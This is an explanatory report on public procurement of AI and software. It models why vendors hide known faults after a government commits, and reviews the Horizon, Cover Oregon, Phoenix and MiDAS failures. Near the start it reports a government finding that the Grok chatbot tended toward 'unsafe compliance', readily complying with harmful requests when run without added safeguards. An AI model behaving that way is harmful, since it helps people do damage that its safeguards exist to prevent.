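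The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) described a report that a GSA team had sent to senior officials. The report found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that the model too readily complied with harmful requests when it ran without extra safeguards. People familiar with the matter said that GSA had kept Grok off USAi largely for safety reasons. GSA replied that it had evaluated the model rigorously and followed its procedures.

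Both accounts could be accurate, since a model may be unsafe without safeguards and acceptable with them. An outsider can't judge without the results, which GSA does not appear to have published. The National Security Agency reviewed Grok and other models in November 2024, eight months before the Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI. The review was classified, but it reportedly found security concerns particular to Grok, which deterred some parts of the Pentagon but not the office that made the award.

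Senator Warren (2026) asked Hegseth in March whether the Pentagon had carried out any test and evaluation of Grok. Her letter relied on the Journal's reporting, so it does not independently confirm it. The concerns in these reports are mostly about safety and security, not accuracy.

### Tests on data the vendor has never seen

The best evidence an agency can get before it signs comes from testing the system on its own data. In its guidance, the White House's Office of Management and Budget says agencies should evaluate AI on data that the vendor cannot access and that resembles what the system will handle in use. GAO does not describe an agency doing this in any of the 13 purchases it covers.

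The benefits agency could draw 473 recent claims at random, the number it needs if it allows one error, and have senior caseworkers decide the right answer for each. At 15 minutes a claim, that would take only about 118 hours, or three working weeks for one person. The agency could also compare vendors by giving all the bidders the same claims.

Keeping the data secret is the hard part. Many AI vendors run their models on their own servers, so they receive the test claims as soon as the test begins. The vendor still lacks the answers, but its engineers could study the claims and prepare for a second attempt. The agency should use new claims for each round, or have the vendor install the model on computers that the agency controls. Claims also contain personal information, and the agency may have to agree with vendors on how they will store and delete it before testing starts. The agency can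 easily remove names. Removing dates of employment as well would protect claimants better, but the tool needs to read those dates.

Withheld data must cover the cases where trouble is likely. FEMA officials, for example, expected the agency's damage model to do worse outside familiar regions. A random sample of photographs from one familiar region could not have shown whether it did, so a better test would have included several regions.

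Even a well-designed test of this kind measures the tool by itself. Caseworkers may overrule the tool when it is right or trust it when it is wrong, and the agency will not learn from 473 old claims which they do more often.

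## Why might an early commitment lead a vendor to hide faults?

Once an agency has signed a contract, the vendor usually learns of new faults first, because its engineers read the error logs and run most of the tests. Suppose the vendor of the benefits tool discovers, three months after the award, that the tool wrongly sorts a fifth of the claims from people with two part-time jobs. Nobody at the agency has noticed, so the vendor can choose whether to report the fault.

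### The vendor's choice

If the vendor reports the fault, it has to pay for the repair and may lose the contract. If it keeps quiet, it pays nothing unless someone else finds the fault. Let r be the cost of the repair, P the profit the vendor still expects from the contract, and c the chance that the agency cancels on hearing the news. Let d be the chance that someone else discovers a fault the vendor has hidden, and L the vendor's loss if that happens. A vendor that cares only about money reports the fault when

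r + cP < dL.

Suppose a fault costs $2 million to repair, and reporting it brings a 30% chance that the buyer cancels a contract worth $40 million in profit. If the vendor hides the fault and is caught, it loses $50 million, made up of the $40 million profit and $10 million for repairs, lawyers and lost sales elsewhere. Reporting the fault has an expected cost of $14 million (2 + 0.3 × 40). With a 25% chance of discovery, hiding it has an expected cost of $12.5 million (0.25 × 50), so the vendor hides it. If the chance of discovery is above 28% (14 divided by 50), the vendor does better to report the fault.

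The figures are invented, and the model omits the option of fixing the fault without telling anyone. That would cost only 2, and a vendor that runs the tool on its own servers could perhaps do it overnight. The model therefore applies only to faults whose repair the agency would notice, for instance because the vendor needs more of the agency's data or has to miss a delivery date. It also treats the vendor as a single person, but in a real company the engineer who finds the fault may want to report it even if the sales director, whose bonus depends on the contract, does not.

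### What a commitment changes

A larger award that the government can still cancel gives the vendor more to lose by reporting a fault, but it favours hiding mainly when discovery would come late, after the vendor has earned much of the profit. Suppose the profit at stake doubles to 80, so that reporting the fault costs the vendor 26. If the loss if caught stays at 50, the vendor hides the fault unless the chance of discovery is above 52%. If discovery would instead cost the vendor the whole 80, plus the same 10 in other losses, that threshold is 29%, almost what it was before the profit doubled.

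A firm order gives the vendor less reason to hide faults. If the agency has to buy the tool whether or not it has a fault, the vendor can report the fault without losing the sale and pay only for the repair.

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, reached a similar conclusion about employers and managers. In their model, a manager privately learns how likely his project is to succeed. The employer can get an honest early warning at no extra cost if, and only if, her response will not affect the outcome. Cancellation does affect it, and because nobody then finds out how the project would have ended, the employer loses evidence of how hard the manager worked. Her best policy is to promise in advance to continue some projects even when she expects them to lose money. She should also pay a manager who warns of failure more than one whose project fails without warning, but less than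 one who succeeds.

This is only moderate support for firm orders, because when cancellation is impossible, the manager in the model gains nothing by either hiding or reporting bad news, so a little embarrassment could keep a real manager quiet. A commitment can also be firm for a limited time. In *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, Green and Taylor (2016) looked for the best contract when only the person doing the work can see how it is going. The contract they found guarantees funding up to a set date. A worker who reports progress by then gets a fairly short final deadline. Otherwise, the worker goes on probation, during which the funder may end the project at random.

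Commitment can also make officials less eager to look for faults, which lowers the chance of discovery. Suppose the agency could not cancel an order even after catching the vendor hiding a fault. The vendor then risks only the other 10. It still reports the fault if the chance of discovery is 25%, but hides it if the chance is 15%.

| Commitment | Chance of discovery | Cost of reporting | Cost of hiding | Vendor's choice | Tipping point |
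|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellable award | 25% | 14 | 12.5 | Hide | 28% |
| Twice the profit, same loss if caught | 25% | 26 | 12.5 | Hide | 52% |
| Twice the profit, all of it lost if caught | 25% | 26 | 22.5 | Hide | 29% |
| Firm order, unless the vendor hides a fault | 25% | 2 | 12.5 | Report | 4% |
| Firm order in all circumstances | 25% | 2 | 2.5 | Report | 20% |
| Firm order in all circumstances, officials look less | 15% | 2 | 1.5 | Hide | 20% |

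Truly firm orders are unusual in the United States, where the government can normally end an ordinary contract at any time. But an agency may be very unlikely to cancel a system that its staff rely on or that a minister has praised in public. The vendor of such a system has less to fear from reporting a fault or from an inspection.

Vendors also have reasons to hide faults before any commitment, as Evolv's edited test report showed. A vendor still competing for the work might have a 60% chance of losing it if it admits a fault. Admitting the fault would then cost 26, so the vendor would keep quiet unless the chance of discovery was above 52%. If the agency runs an independent test before it commits, and the test has an 80% chance of finding the fault, hiding it costs 40 and the vendor admits it. On these figures, waiting for evidence before buying makes vendors more honest because somebody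 tests the tool, and an agency that committed early but ran the same test would get much of the same benefit.

### Why silence does not give the vendor away

In theory, an agency could do without a vendor's willingness to volunteer its faults by treating silence as an admission of them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who may say nothing about the number inside but may not lie. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said so and charged more. Every seller therefore does best to state the true number.

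Competing sellers can be expected to disclose quality, since those with good products want to stand out. Grossman showed that even a monopolist who will never see the buyer again would disclose it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data but cannot falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is bad, so the salesman reveals everything. Economists call this result unravelling.

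Yet many AI vendors reveal very little, even on questionnaires that ask about performance. One reason is that unravelling requires claims that a buyer can easily check. Grossman contrasted the number of oranges in a box with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and an accuracy figure from a vendor's own unexplained tests is closer to the doctor's claim. For such products, Grossman proposed a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down, but a wrongly paid benefit claim is much harder to notice.

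Unravelling also requires the buyer to know that the seller has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) are the standard sources on what happens when the buyer does not know this. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) summarises the idea that buyers who hear nothing cannot tell whether the seller is withholding bad news or never had any news. A seller with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass as one who has no news.

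Suppose, in Grossman's apple example, that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and only half the sellers have counted their apples. An uncounted box holds 50 apples on average, so a buyer can no longer assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Once buyers' guesses match sellers' behaviour, buyers expect about 41 apples in an unlabelled box, and sellers who have counted fewer than that say nothing. If nine in ten sellers have counted, the figure falls to about 24. A vendor's silence is therefore stronger evidence of faults when nearly all vendors test, but too little is known about how many AI vendors test their products properly.

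Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to review only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, much as a vendor picks the cases for a demonstration. A rational buyer allows for this but still learns less than they would from all the data.

Even a heavier penalty for withholding might not help. In Dye's 2015 model, a seller caught withholding information pays damages in proportion to how much the buyer overpaid. Over a wide range of cases, higher damages lead the seller to disclose less often, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller discloses nothing. Dye (2017), the published version of *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, reports the same effect when the chance of being caught rises. *No news is good news* (2016), however, uses a different model and finds that the risk of a lawsuit leads to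 early disclosure of bad news. Dye's effect depends on what buyers will pay, so it probably matters more while vendors are bidding than after the agency has fixed the price.

### Profits that come later

The profit at stake can be far larger than the contract the vendor has signed. Rogerson (1989), in *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation*, argues that defence procurement has to reward innovation with profits on production contracts, which act as prizes. Using stock-market data, Rogerson estimated the prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found them large.

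These prizes arise because firms compete for the development contract, often years before anyone sets the price of the first production batch. By then the winner is the only supplier. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA, 2013), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, explains that a fixed-price production contract also rewards the company for getting its costs below the agreed price. In another paper, IDA stresses that the resulting profits do not imply improper behaviour by either side. Cioaca (2025), in *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*, notes that US research contracts often carry an unwritten promise of production work. Such a promise can count as an early commitment.

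A vendor with a $2 million prototype agreement may therefore have $40 million in mind when it decides whether to report a fault. Rewarding a system that works gives the vendor a good reason to make it work, but also a reason to make a poor system look good if the officials awarding the money can't tell the difference.

A company may bid less than it expects to spend, planning to recover the money through contract changes or follow-on orders at higher prices, a practice procurement officials call "buying in". More of its return then depends on the later stages, so it has more to lose if a fault comes out early.

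But a low winning bid may also be an honest mistake. Milgrom's paper also analyses auctions, in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. The equivalent in procurement is the vendor that most underestimated the cost. If five honest vendors estimate the cost of the same job, and are typically off by about 10% either way, the lowest estimate will be about 12% too low on average. Experienced bidders can allow for this by raising their bids, but a company new to government work may not.

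### Money already spent

A government agency may keep paying for a project that it would have rejected had it known the full cost. Suppose a good tool costs the agency 100 and is worth 130, while a bad one costs 100 and then needs another 100 before it is worth 130. The agency would not knowingly spend 200 on the bad tool. But once it has spent the first 100, it will spend another 100 to get something worth 130. A vendor that foresees this has little reason to admit beforehand that its tool is bad.

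Economists call this problem the soft budget constraint. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) analyses it for lenders, who cannot tell good projects from bad ones at the start and may keep financing the bad ones after sinking money into them. Spreading credit among many lenders can help because it lets them commit not to refinance, which deters entrepreneurs from starting bad projects.

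A strict limit on extra money should deter vendors with bad tools from bidding. But if a vendor finds a fault after signing, the limit also makes cancellation more likely, which encourages the vendor to hide the fault, as described earlier. A more generous agency gets more bad tools at the start but more honesty later. To avoid both problems, an agency needs to keep its limit strict and find faults without relying on the vendor.

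### Officials who would rather not know

Officials may resist bad news about a purchase they chose. Rogerson's *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (1994) treats incentive problems inside government as part of the procurement problem, alongside those between government and companies. Psychologists describe a related tendency, escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it.

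In a classic experiment, Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a company's financial vice-president. Some chose which of two divisions would get extra research money, while others learned that somebody else had chosen. Staw then told them how the chosen division had done and gave them $20 million to divide. Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it go badly gave that division about $13 million on average. The other groups gave it about $8 million to $9.5 million.

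Michael Bowen (1987), in *The Escalation Phenomenon Reexamined*, objected that the results the students saw were ambiguous. A division that is doing badly may need more research money, so giving it more was not clearly a mistake. This is a fair objection to calling the students irrational, but it does not explain why students who saw the same bad results gave less when somebody else had made the first choice. Real agencies do sometimes stop, as the Army did with its longer-range howitzer and Veterans Affairs did with SoKat, but both stopped before production, when they had less to defend.

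An official who believes strongly in a project may also blame the person who reports a problem with it. *Ignorance is bliss* (Sun, 2019) models a manager who has chosen a project on good information and responds to a negative report by doubting the competence of the person running the project, not the project itself. That person expects this and reports less bad news. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) finds that enthusiasm also weakens reporting terms. If a project looks promising enough at the start, the person doing the work commits to report only that it is finished, but if it looks doubtful, he must also promise to report a missed milestone to win the funding. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that a vendor will face fewer awkward questions about a system its buyer already admires.

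Some promoters may mislead on purpose. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun across all the projects was 28%. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasoned that honest errors would go in both directions and shrink as forecasters learned. They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to get projects approved.

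*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau, 2013) gave a more innocent explanation. Governments tend to approve the projects with the most attractive forecasts, many of which are too optimistic by chance. Approved projects will therefore overrun on average even if every forecaster is honest, just as the lowest of five honest bids is usually too low. This could also explain why forecasts did not improve. Promoters may still be lying, but showing that requires evidence of what they knew when they made the forecast, since overruns alone cannot prove it.

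### Vendors that never looked

A vendor may prefer not to test its product, so that it has no known faults to hide. In the original example, a vendor that knows about the fault expects to lose at least 12.5, whichever choice it makes. A vendor that doesn't know about it loses something only if somebody else finds it, which has a 25% chance of happening. The vendor then has to repair the fault and faces the same 30% chance of cancellation, at a combined expected cost of 14. Its expected loss is therefore 3.5, so learning about the fault makes it worse off by 9.

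Testing does benefit the vendor, since good results help it to sell and it can quietly repair some of the faults it finds. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that a duty to disclose reduces these benefits. In the paper's model, companies can pay to learn how much harm their products may do. More of them test if they may keep bad results to themselves, and more good news reaches buyers. If they have to publish everything, buyers learn all that the companies know, but the companies know less because fewer of them test. Either rule can be better for society, depending on the costs and on how useful the information is.

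Shavell's 1994 paper was more favourable to a duty on sellers to disclose, because sellers who can stay silent have too much reason to acquire information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, later found that if sellers know more than buyers before investigating, a duty to disclose no longer gives the ideal result, and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. AI vendors usually start out knowing more than their buyers.

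Polinsky and Shavell add that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if the government could also perfectly control how much companies test. Regulators have only partial control. US rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one. An agency buying one system is better placed than a regulator of a whole industry because it can specify the tests it wants, including one on claims from people with two part-time jobs.

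A vendor that hides a fault can look the same to the agency as one that doesn't know about it, because in both cases the agency hears nothing until something goes wrong. Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the two.

| Evidence | If the vendor hid the fault | If the vendor did not know |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's test records | They show the fault before the vendor told the agency that all was well | No test covered the fault, or the tests missed it |
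| The weeks before an independent test | The vendor suddenly reports old faults | New faults appear only once the test begins |
| Faults the vendor did not report | Mostly those serious enough to threaten the contract | Serious and trivial ones alike, wherever the vendor did not test |
| The vendor's response when a user reports the fault | Delay, or a denial that its own records contradict | Surprise, then an investigation |

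Dated test records are the best of these, but they can mislead. A vendor that expects bad results may cancel or narrow a test, leaving no record of the fault. Messages about why it did so would then matter more than the results. Investigators also need the agency's files, in case officials knew about the fault, as FEMA officials did.

Comparing contracts would test the claim about early commitment more directly. If the reasoning here is right, vendors should hide faults most often under large, cancellable awards with little independent testing, and less often under firm orders with regular inspections. Researchers would have to count the faults that vendors knew about and did not report, rather than all faults, because an agency that tests more will find more. They can do that only for faults that eventually came out.

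## Did vendors or officials hide faults in earlier public software failures?

Companies and governments rarely publish the test records and internal messages that would show whether a vendor hid a fault, but an inquiry, lawsuit or audit after a serious failure can make them public. This happened with the accounting system in Britain's post offices, Oregon's health insurance exchange and the Canadian government's payroll system. These were ordinary software projects, not AI, but in each case a government committed to the software before anyone had shown that it worked.

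### Horizon's contract

Horizon is the system that British post offices use to record sales and keep their accounts. Subpostmasters run most of the branches as their own businesses. In May 1996 the Post Office and the Department of Social Security hired ICL Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL, which is now part of Fujitsu, to build it. According to Fujitsu's closing submissions to the public inquiry, the contest drew 92 expressions of interest and came down to three bidders. Officials liked Pathway's technical design least of the three, but no other bidder met the government's terms on risk.

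Under those terms, Pathway paid for development and would earn its money from use of the system. The government expected Horizon to be in every post office, more than 18,000 in all, by the end of 1998. By May 1999 it was in 204 of them, according to a minister's statement to Parliament in Hansard's *HC Deb 14 May 1999 vol 331 c222W* (1999). Later that month the social security department withdrew, and a benefit payment card that had been central to the project was dropped. The government agreed in principle with ICL to continue the rest, as Hansard's *HC Deb 24 May 1999 vol 332 c21W* (1999) records.

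The Post Office signed a new contract on 28 July 1999, during a live trial in about 300 branches. Post Office Counters Ltd (1999), as the company was then called, summarised the main changes for managers.

| Term | Old contracts | New contract |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | By usage | Stage payments on acceptance and during roll-out, then largely fixed charges |
| Limit on medium-severity faults at acceptance | 10 in total | 20 in total, or 10 under any one specification |
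| High-severity faults that would block acceptance | 1 | 1 |
| Risk of a late roll-out or low business volumes | Largely Pathway's | Largely the Post Office's |

The Post Office could still leave the contract, but unless Pathway was in default, leaving required a year's notice and a fee based on Pathway's unrecovered costs and lost profits.

### What Pathway knew in 1998

Almost a year before that contract, Pathway's own staff had found serious trouble in EPOSS, the counter software that recorded sales and produced each branch's accounts. They were logging faults faster than the developers could fix them, so Pathway set up a task force in August 1998. The task force reported "significant deficiencies in the EPOSS product, its code and design", according to Post Office Limited's closing submissions. Computer Weekly quoted a harsher passage from the report, in which the task force said that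 whoever wrote the code had "no understanding of elementary mathematics".

David McDonnell, who helped write that report, joined the EPOSS team as deputy development manager in the spring of 1998. He told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, in the hearing transcript *16 November 2022* (2022), that two of the eight developers were very capable, two were mediocre, and three or four "just weren't up to it". He found no low-level design documents, coding standards or peer reviews. The number of new faults should have fallen as the software matured, but it stayed high, and the faults became more complex.

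McDonnell was speaking 24 years later, and memories that old are unreliable. The 1998 report is better evidence, though it's partly his own work. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry’s expert IT witness ‘troubled’ by his findings* reported that Charles Cipione, the inquiry's IT expert, thought one code sample in the report was so bad that it "had to be a joke". Fujitsu points out that nobody, including Cipione, has been able to examine the full code from that time.

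A later internal audit advised Pathway to consider rewriting some or all of EPOSS. Pathway's technical staff held workshops and compared 13 possible improvements. In March 1999 they rated a rewrite of the cash account, the part that produced each branch's weekly accounts, as expensive, risky and of little benefit. McDonnell told the inquiry that the ranking should have been reversed. Rewriting software can introduce new faults, so Pathway may have had honest reasons to choose smaller repairs, but it made that choice for a customer that apparently had not seen the report.

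### Who told the Post Office?

The Post Office and Fujitsu disagree about this, and both have an interest in the answer. The Post Office later used Horizon's data to prosecute people, so it looks better if Fujitsu deceived it, while Fujitsu looks better if the Post Office knew about the faults.

Post Office Limited relies on evidence from several of its former managers. David Miller, who ran the Horizon programme for the Post Office, called the task force's report "very significant" and said he first saw it during the inquiry. Jeremy Folkes, who helped check the system, said the report would have tipped the balance toward abandoning the project. Two Pathway managers, Michael Coombs and Peter Jeram, agreed that Pathway should have told the Post Office what it thought of EPOSS. Post Office Limited concludes that Pathway's silence "must have been a deliberate decision".

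Fujitsu replies that the Post Office had known of weaknesses in EPOSS since 1996, that the companies discussed lists of open faults, and that Miller accepted he would have known the task force existed. Jan Holmes, the audit manager who wrote the report with McDonnell, said Pathway was very unlikely to share internal audits with the Post Office because the audits were for Pathway's own managers.

Even if the Post Office knew the product had problems, there is fairly strong evidence, from both sides, that it did not know Pathway's own reviewers wanted to consider rewriting it. The evidence of motive is weaker. The original contracts let Pathway treat its design as its own business, and Folkes said Pathway regularly used them to refuse documents. Post Office Limited itself suggests that Pathway held back some design documents partly because they did not exist.

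Witnesses' certainty does little to establish who knew what. McDonnell stated in writing that the Post Office knew the cash account did not work, because Barbara Longley had commented on the fault record. McDonnell described Longley as the Post Office's representative, but she worked for Fujitsu.

### Bargaining over the word "high"

The live trial revealed some of the faults. The most important was incident 376, in which a branch's accounts did not match the transactions behind them. Post Office Counters Ltd's *Report on Acceptance Incident Number 376* (1999) describes how this could happen. The counter sometimes recorded a sale without its start time or another required detail. The program that collected and checked each day's sales overnight failed to pass these incomplete records to the Post Office's central system, so the central record lacked sales that the branch had made.

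In one week of the trial there were 89 such differences in 20 branches, according to Post Office Counters Ltd's *Acceptance Incident Numbers 298 and 376* (1999). The next week there were 2,451 in 67 branches, about a fifth of those in the trial. Pathway's own controls had not caught them. The Post Office found them by rebuilding each branch's account from individual sales, a temporary check it intended to drop during roll-out.

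Incident 298 involved screens that froze until staff restarted the computer. The Post Office counted 287 restarts in a week across 324 branches and estimated that each one closed a counter for about 40 minutes. Pathway put the number of restarts at 98, which would still be roughly one a week for every three branches.

A single high-severity fault would block acceptance, but a medium one would not if the two sides agreed on a timetable for repairing it. Folkes said this gave Pathway a "massive incentive" to avoid a high rating. Pathway rated incident 376 medium on 9 August, low on a version of the same form dated 11 August, and medium again at a meeting on 18 August. Post Office Limited says nobody has explained the 11 August version. In 2022 Anthony Oppenheim, Pathway's former commercial and finance director, conceded that the fault was a "show stopper" and that any rating below high was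 indefensible.

Post Office Counters Ltd's *Horizon Programme Acceptance Board Meeting minutes of 18/08/1999* (1999) cover 15 incidents. The two sides had settled six and disagreed about nine, including these five.

| Incident | Post Office's position | Pathway's position |
|---|---|---|
| 376, accounts that did not match | High | Medium |
| 298, frozen screens | High | Medium |
| 218, staff training | High | Medium |
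| 391, physical security at two sites | Medium, no agreed plan | Medium if the Post Office agreed to the repair plan, otherwise low |
| 369, unreliable scanners | Medium, no agreed plan | Not a valid incident |

Pathway's position on incident 391 is the most revealing. An agreement between two companies on a plan to improve a building's security does not itself make the building more secure, but under the contract it determined whether a medium fault was harmless to Pathway or prevented acceptance.

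The Post Office also bargained over severity ratings. *Fax from Keith Baines to Jeff Triggs re Incident Reports (Horizon)* (Baines, 1999), sent to the company's lawyers on 13 August, lists the scanner fault among four that the Post Office rated high. Five days later the rating was medium. A note in the Post Office's draft on incident 298 warns colleagues not to discuss the fault in "Medium severity language", because a high rating would oblige Pathway to correct it.

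So the buyer knew about the accounting fault, and the dispute was over how serious it was. Playing down a fault in this way can do as much damage as hiding it if the buyer gives way. At first the Post Office did not give way, and at the end of the 18 August meeting Miller said that acceptance had failed.

### Acceptance with the faults still open

Five weeks later the Post Office accepted Horizon. In *The Second Supplemental Agreement* (1999), signed on 24 September, Post Office Counters Ltd and ICL Pathway "deemed" that the system had met the conditions. The agreement lists 13 incidents that were still open, including numbers 376, 298 and 218. Pathway promised to use "reasonable endeavours" to fix them.

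The agreement contained real safeguards. Pathway had to pay the Post Office a fixed £228,000, plus £229 for each discrepancy, to keep checking branch accounts. Pathway also had to add its own automatic check. If more than 0.6% of branch accounts had discrepancies, the Post Office could delay the main roll-out, which was due to resume in January 2000 after a planned break.

But most of the commitment came before the first deadline for meeting the 0.6% limit, which was 24 November. The schedule put Horizon in 1,802 branches by the first week of November. Pathway needed 1,800 to receive its full first stage payment of £90 million, and would still get £80 million with 1,600.

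The Post Office suspended the roll-out that month, partly because of incident 376. It agreed to resume in January, after Pathway recorded discrepancies in 0.06% of accounts, a tenth of the agreed limit. Across the planned network of about 18,500 branches, that rate meant about 11 faulty accounts a week, while the limit would have allowed 111.

That measure also covered only one type of fault, a mismatch between a branch's accounts and the sales that reached the central system. A fault that put the same wrong figure in both would not have shown up. The Post Office treated incident 376 as closed in March 2000, though Cipione could not tell from the papers whether Pathway had fixed the fault. One of Pathway's fault records, opened that May and closed in September, ends with the advice to "hope for the best" from the next software release.

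Subpostmasters, who had the most to lose, had the least information. Pathway agreed to cover losses that incident 376 caused the Post Office until the new check was in place, and to give the Post Office's auditors the explanations they needed. Subpostmasters were not parties to the agreement. Some had already warned during the live trial that "a tragedy was not far away", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office and subpostmaster federation given huge red flag over Horizon problems*. In August 1999, a Pathway manager signed a form about incident 376 acknowledging that a subpostmaster might have to account for an error "produced by system failure rather than human failure".

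### From known faults to prosecutions

Over the following years the Post Office prosecuted more than 700 subpostmasters for theft, fraud and similar crimes on the basis of Horizon data. It told people who complained of unexplained shortfalls that nobody else had the problem, and did not admit errors until a High Court case that ended in December 2019, Computer Weekly reported.

The Post Office had chances to learn more. Mark Kelly, a subpostmaster with a computer science degree, told the inquiry that he reported a bug to both companies in 2006 and that neither acted (reported in Computer Weekly). When the Post Office considered the system's reliability again in 2010, it had an executive write an internal report defending Horizon instead of commissioning an independent investigation. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* describes how the inquiry's lawyer thoroughly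 criticised that report.

Disorganisation may explain some of this. At a Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) hearing, the Post Office accepted that it had failed to pass key information about Horizon up, down or across the organisation. But the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, was harsher in the first volume of the final report, published in July 2025. He concluded that the Post Office's leaders should have realised the system had faults, yet they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). In its *Phase 4 Written Closing Submissions* (2024), Fujitsu apologised for supporting the prosecutions.

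That first volume covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Later volumes will cover the events of 1999, and Williams said in July 2026 that they were still some months from completion (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). He had already sent warning letters to the people and organisations that Volumes 2 and 3 criticise. Until those volumes appear, the account of who hid what in 1998 and 1999 rests on documents, testimony and the arguments of interested parties. The police are also waiting for the full report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

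The Horizon case gives some support to the claim about early commitment. In late 1998 Pathway had a large contract that the government could cancel, had spent its own money, and faced a buyer with limited access to its work. A vendor should be most tempted to keep quiet under those conditions, and Pathway does seem to have kept its worst assessment to itself. But the buyer, the Post Office, denied faults for the longest. By then it was relying on Horizon in court, so admitting a fault could have cast doubt on its past prosecutions.

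### Oregon's health insurance exchange

In 2011 Oregon hired the software company Oracle to help build Cover Oregon, a website where residents would compare and buy health insurance under the federal Affordable Care Act. The state managed the project itself, without hiring a company to integrate the parts, and paid Oracle largely by the hour. The site had to open on 1 October 2013.

Oregon's health insurance exchange website did not open to the public on time, and residents could never use it to enrol from start to finish. The state hired hundreds of people to process paper applications, then moved to the federal website in 2014.

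Maximus, a contractor that the state paid to monitor the project, repeatedly warned state officials of serious risks before the launch. After the failure, Governor John Kitzhaber commissioned a review from another company, First Data. In its report, published in March 2014, First Data criticised the state's divided authority, poor communication and decision to act as its own integrator.

The two sides sued each other that August. Oregon accused Oracle of fraud and racketeering, and alleged that it had staged demonstrations to make unfinished functions look as if they worked. Oracle denied this, demanded payment of outstanding bills and blamed the state's management. It also claimed that Kitzhaber's political advisers had abandoned a nearly ready website to protect the governor's re-election campaign.

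Oregon and Oracle settled in September 2016, before a trial could test either side's account. The state valued the settlement at about $100 million, much of it in Oracle software and support instead of cash. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, so the settlement does not establish that the demonstrations were misleading. If they were, Oregon would be a clear case of a vendor concealing faults after it had won the work. Even then, officials also had reports from Maximus, which should have made them doubt a good demonstration.

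### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's government approved a plan in 2009 to replace its ageing payroll system, and in 2011 it hired IBM to adapt a commercial product. The new system, Phoenix, would pay about 290,000 people. The government expected to save $70 million a year, mainly by centralising the work, and departments had shed many of their experienced pay advisers by the time Phoenix went live. Losing these advisers committed the government heavily to Phoenix, apart from the contract, because it would need them if the system failed.

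The best account of what went wrong is a 2018 report by Canada's Auditor General. In 2012 IBM told the responsible department that the system would cost $274 million to build and implement, but the approved budget was $155 million. The executives in charge removed or postponed functions and shortened the schedule to fit the budget, rather than ask for more money. One function they dropped was processing retroactive pay, which matters a great deal in a workforce whose wage agreements are often backdated.

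The executives also cancelled a pilot in one department that would have shown whether Phoenix was ready. They knew of serious weaknesses before the launch, and other departments had raised concerns, but they did not fully inform their own department's top official. No independent body could stop them. Phoenix went live in two stages, in February and April 2016.

Many public servants soon received too little pay, too much or none at all. By mid-2017, outstanding pay errors totaled more than $520 million. The Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight.

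The buyer's own executives did not pass the bad news on. IBM already had the contract when it disclosed the unwelcome figure of $274 million, and the buyer responded by purchasing less software and testing it less. The Auditor General audits government departments, not companies, so the report does not rule out that IBM withheld other information. It does show that officials knew enough to delay the launch even without further disclosures from IBM.

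### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared records, flagged claims that looked inconsistent and, in many cases, made fraud findings without human review. Those claimants then faced demands for repayment and heavy penalties.

The state later reviewed 22,427 of these automated decisions and found that 93% were wrong. A wider count found that 85% of 40,195 automated decisions were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. These are error rates for fraud findings, not for all claims, so they are the relevant figures for a person accused of fraud.

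The agency does not appear to have published any measurement of this kind before the launch. Even a very small one would have revealed the problem. If 85% of the system's accusations were wrong, a caseworker who checked 20 would expect to find about 17 mistakes, and the chance of finding ten or fewer would be below one in a thousand. There is no good public evidence that the vendors knew the error rate and hid it, and it seems more likely that nobody had measured it.

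### Who kept the bad news back

| Case | Did the vendor hide faults? | Did the buyer disregard warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, 1998–99 | Probably, in the case of the internal report on EPOSS; it played down others | Yes, it accepted the system with 13 incidents open |
| Oregon | Alleged, denied and never decided | Yes, according to the independent reviews |
| Phoenix | No finding, but the audit did not examine the vendor | Yes, according to the Auditor General |
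| Michigan | No good evidence | Unclear, since the error rate seems to have been unknown at launch |

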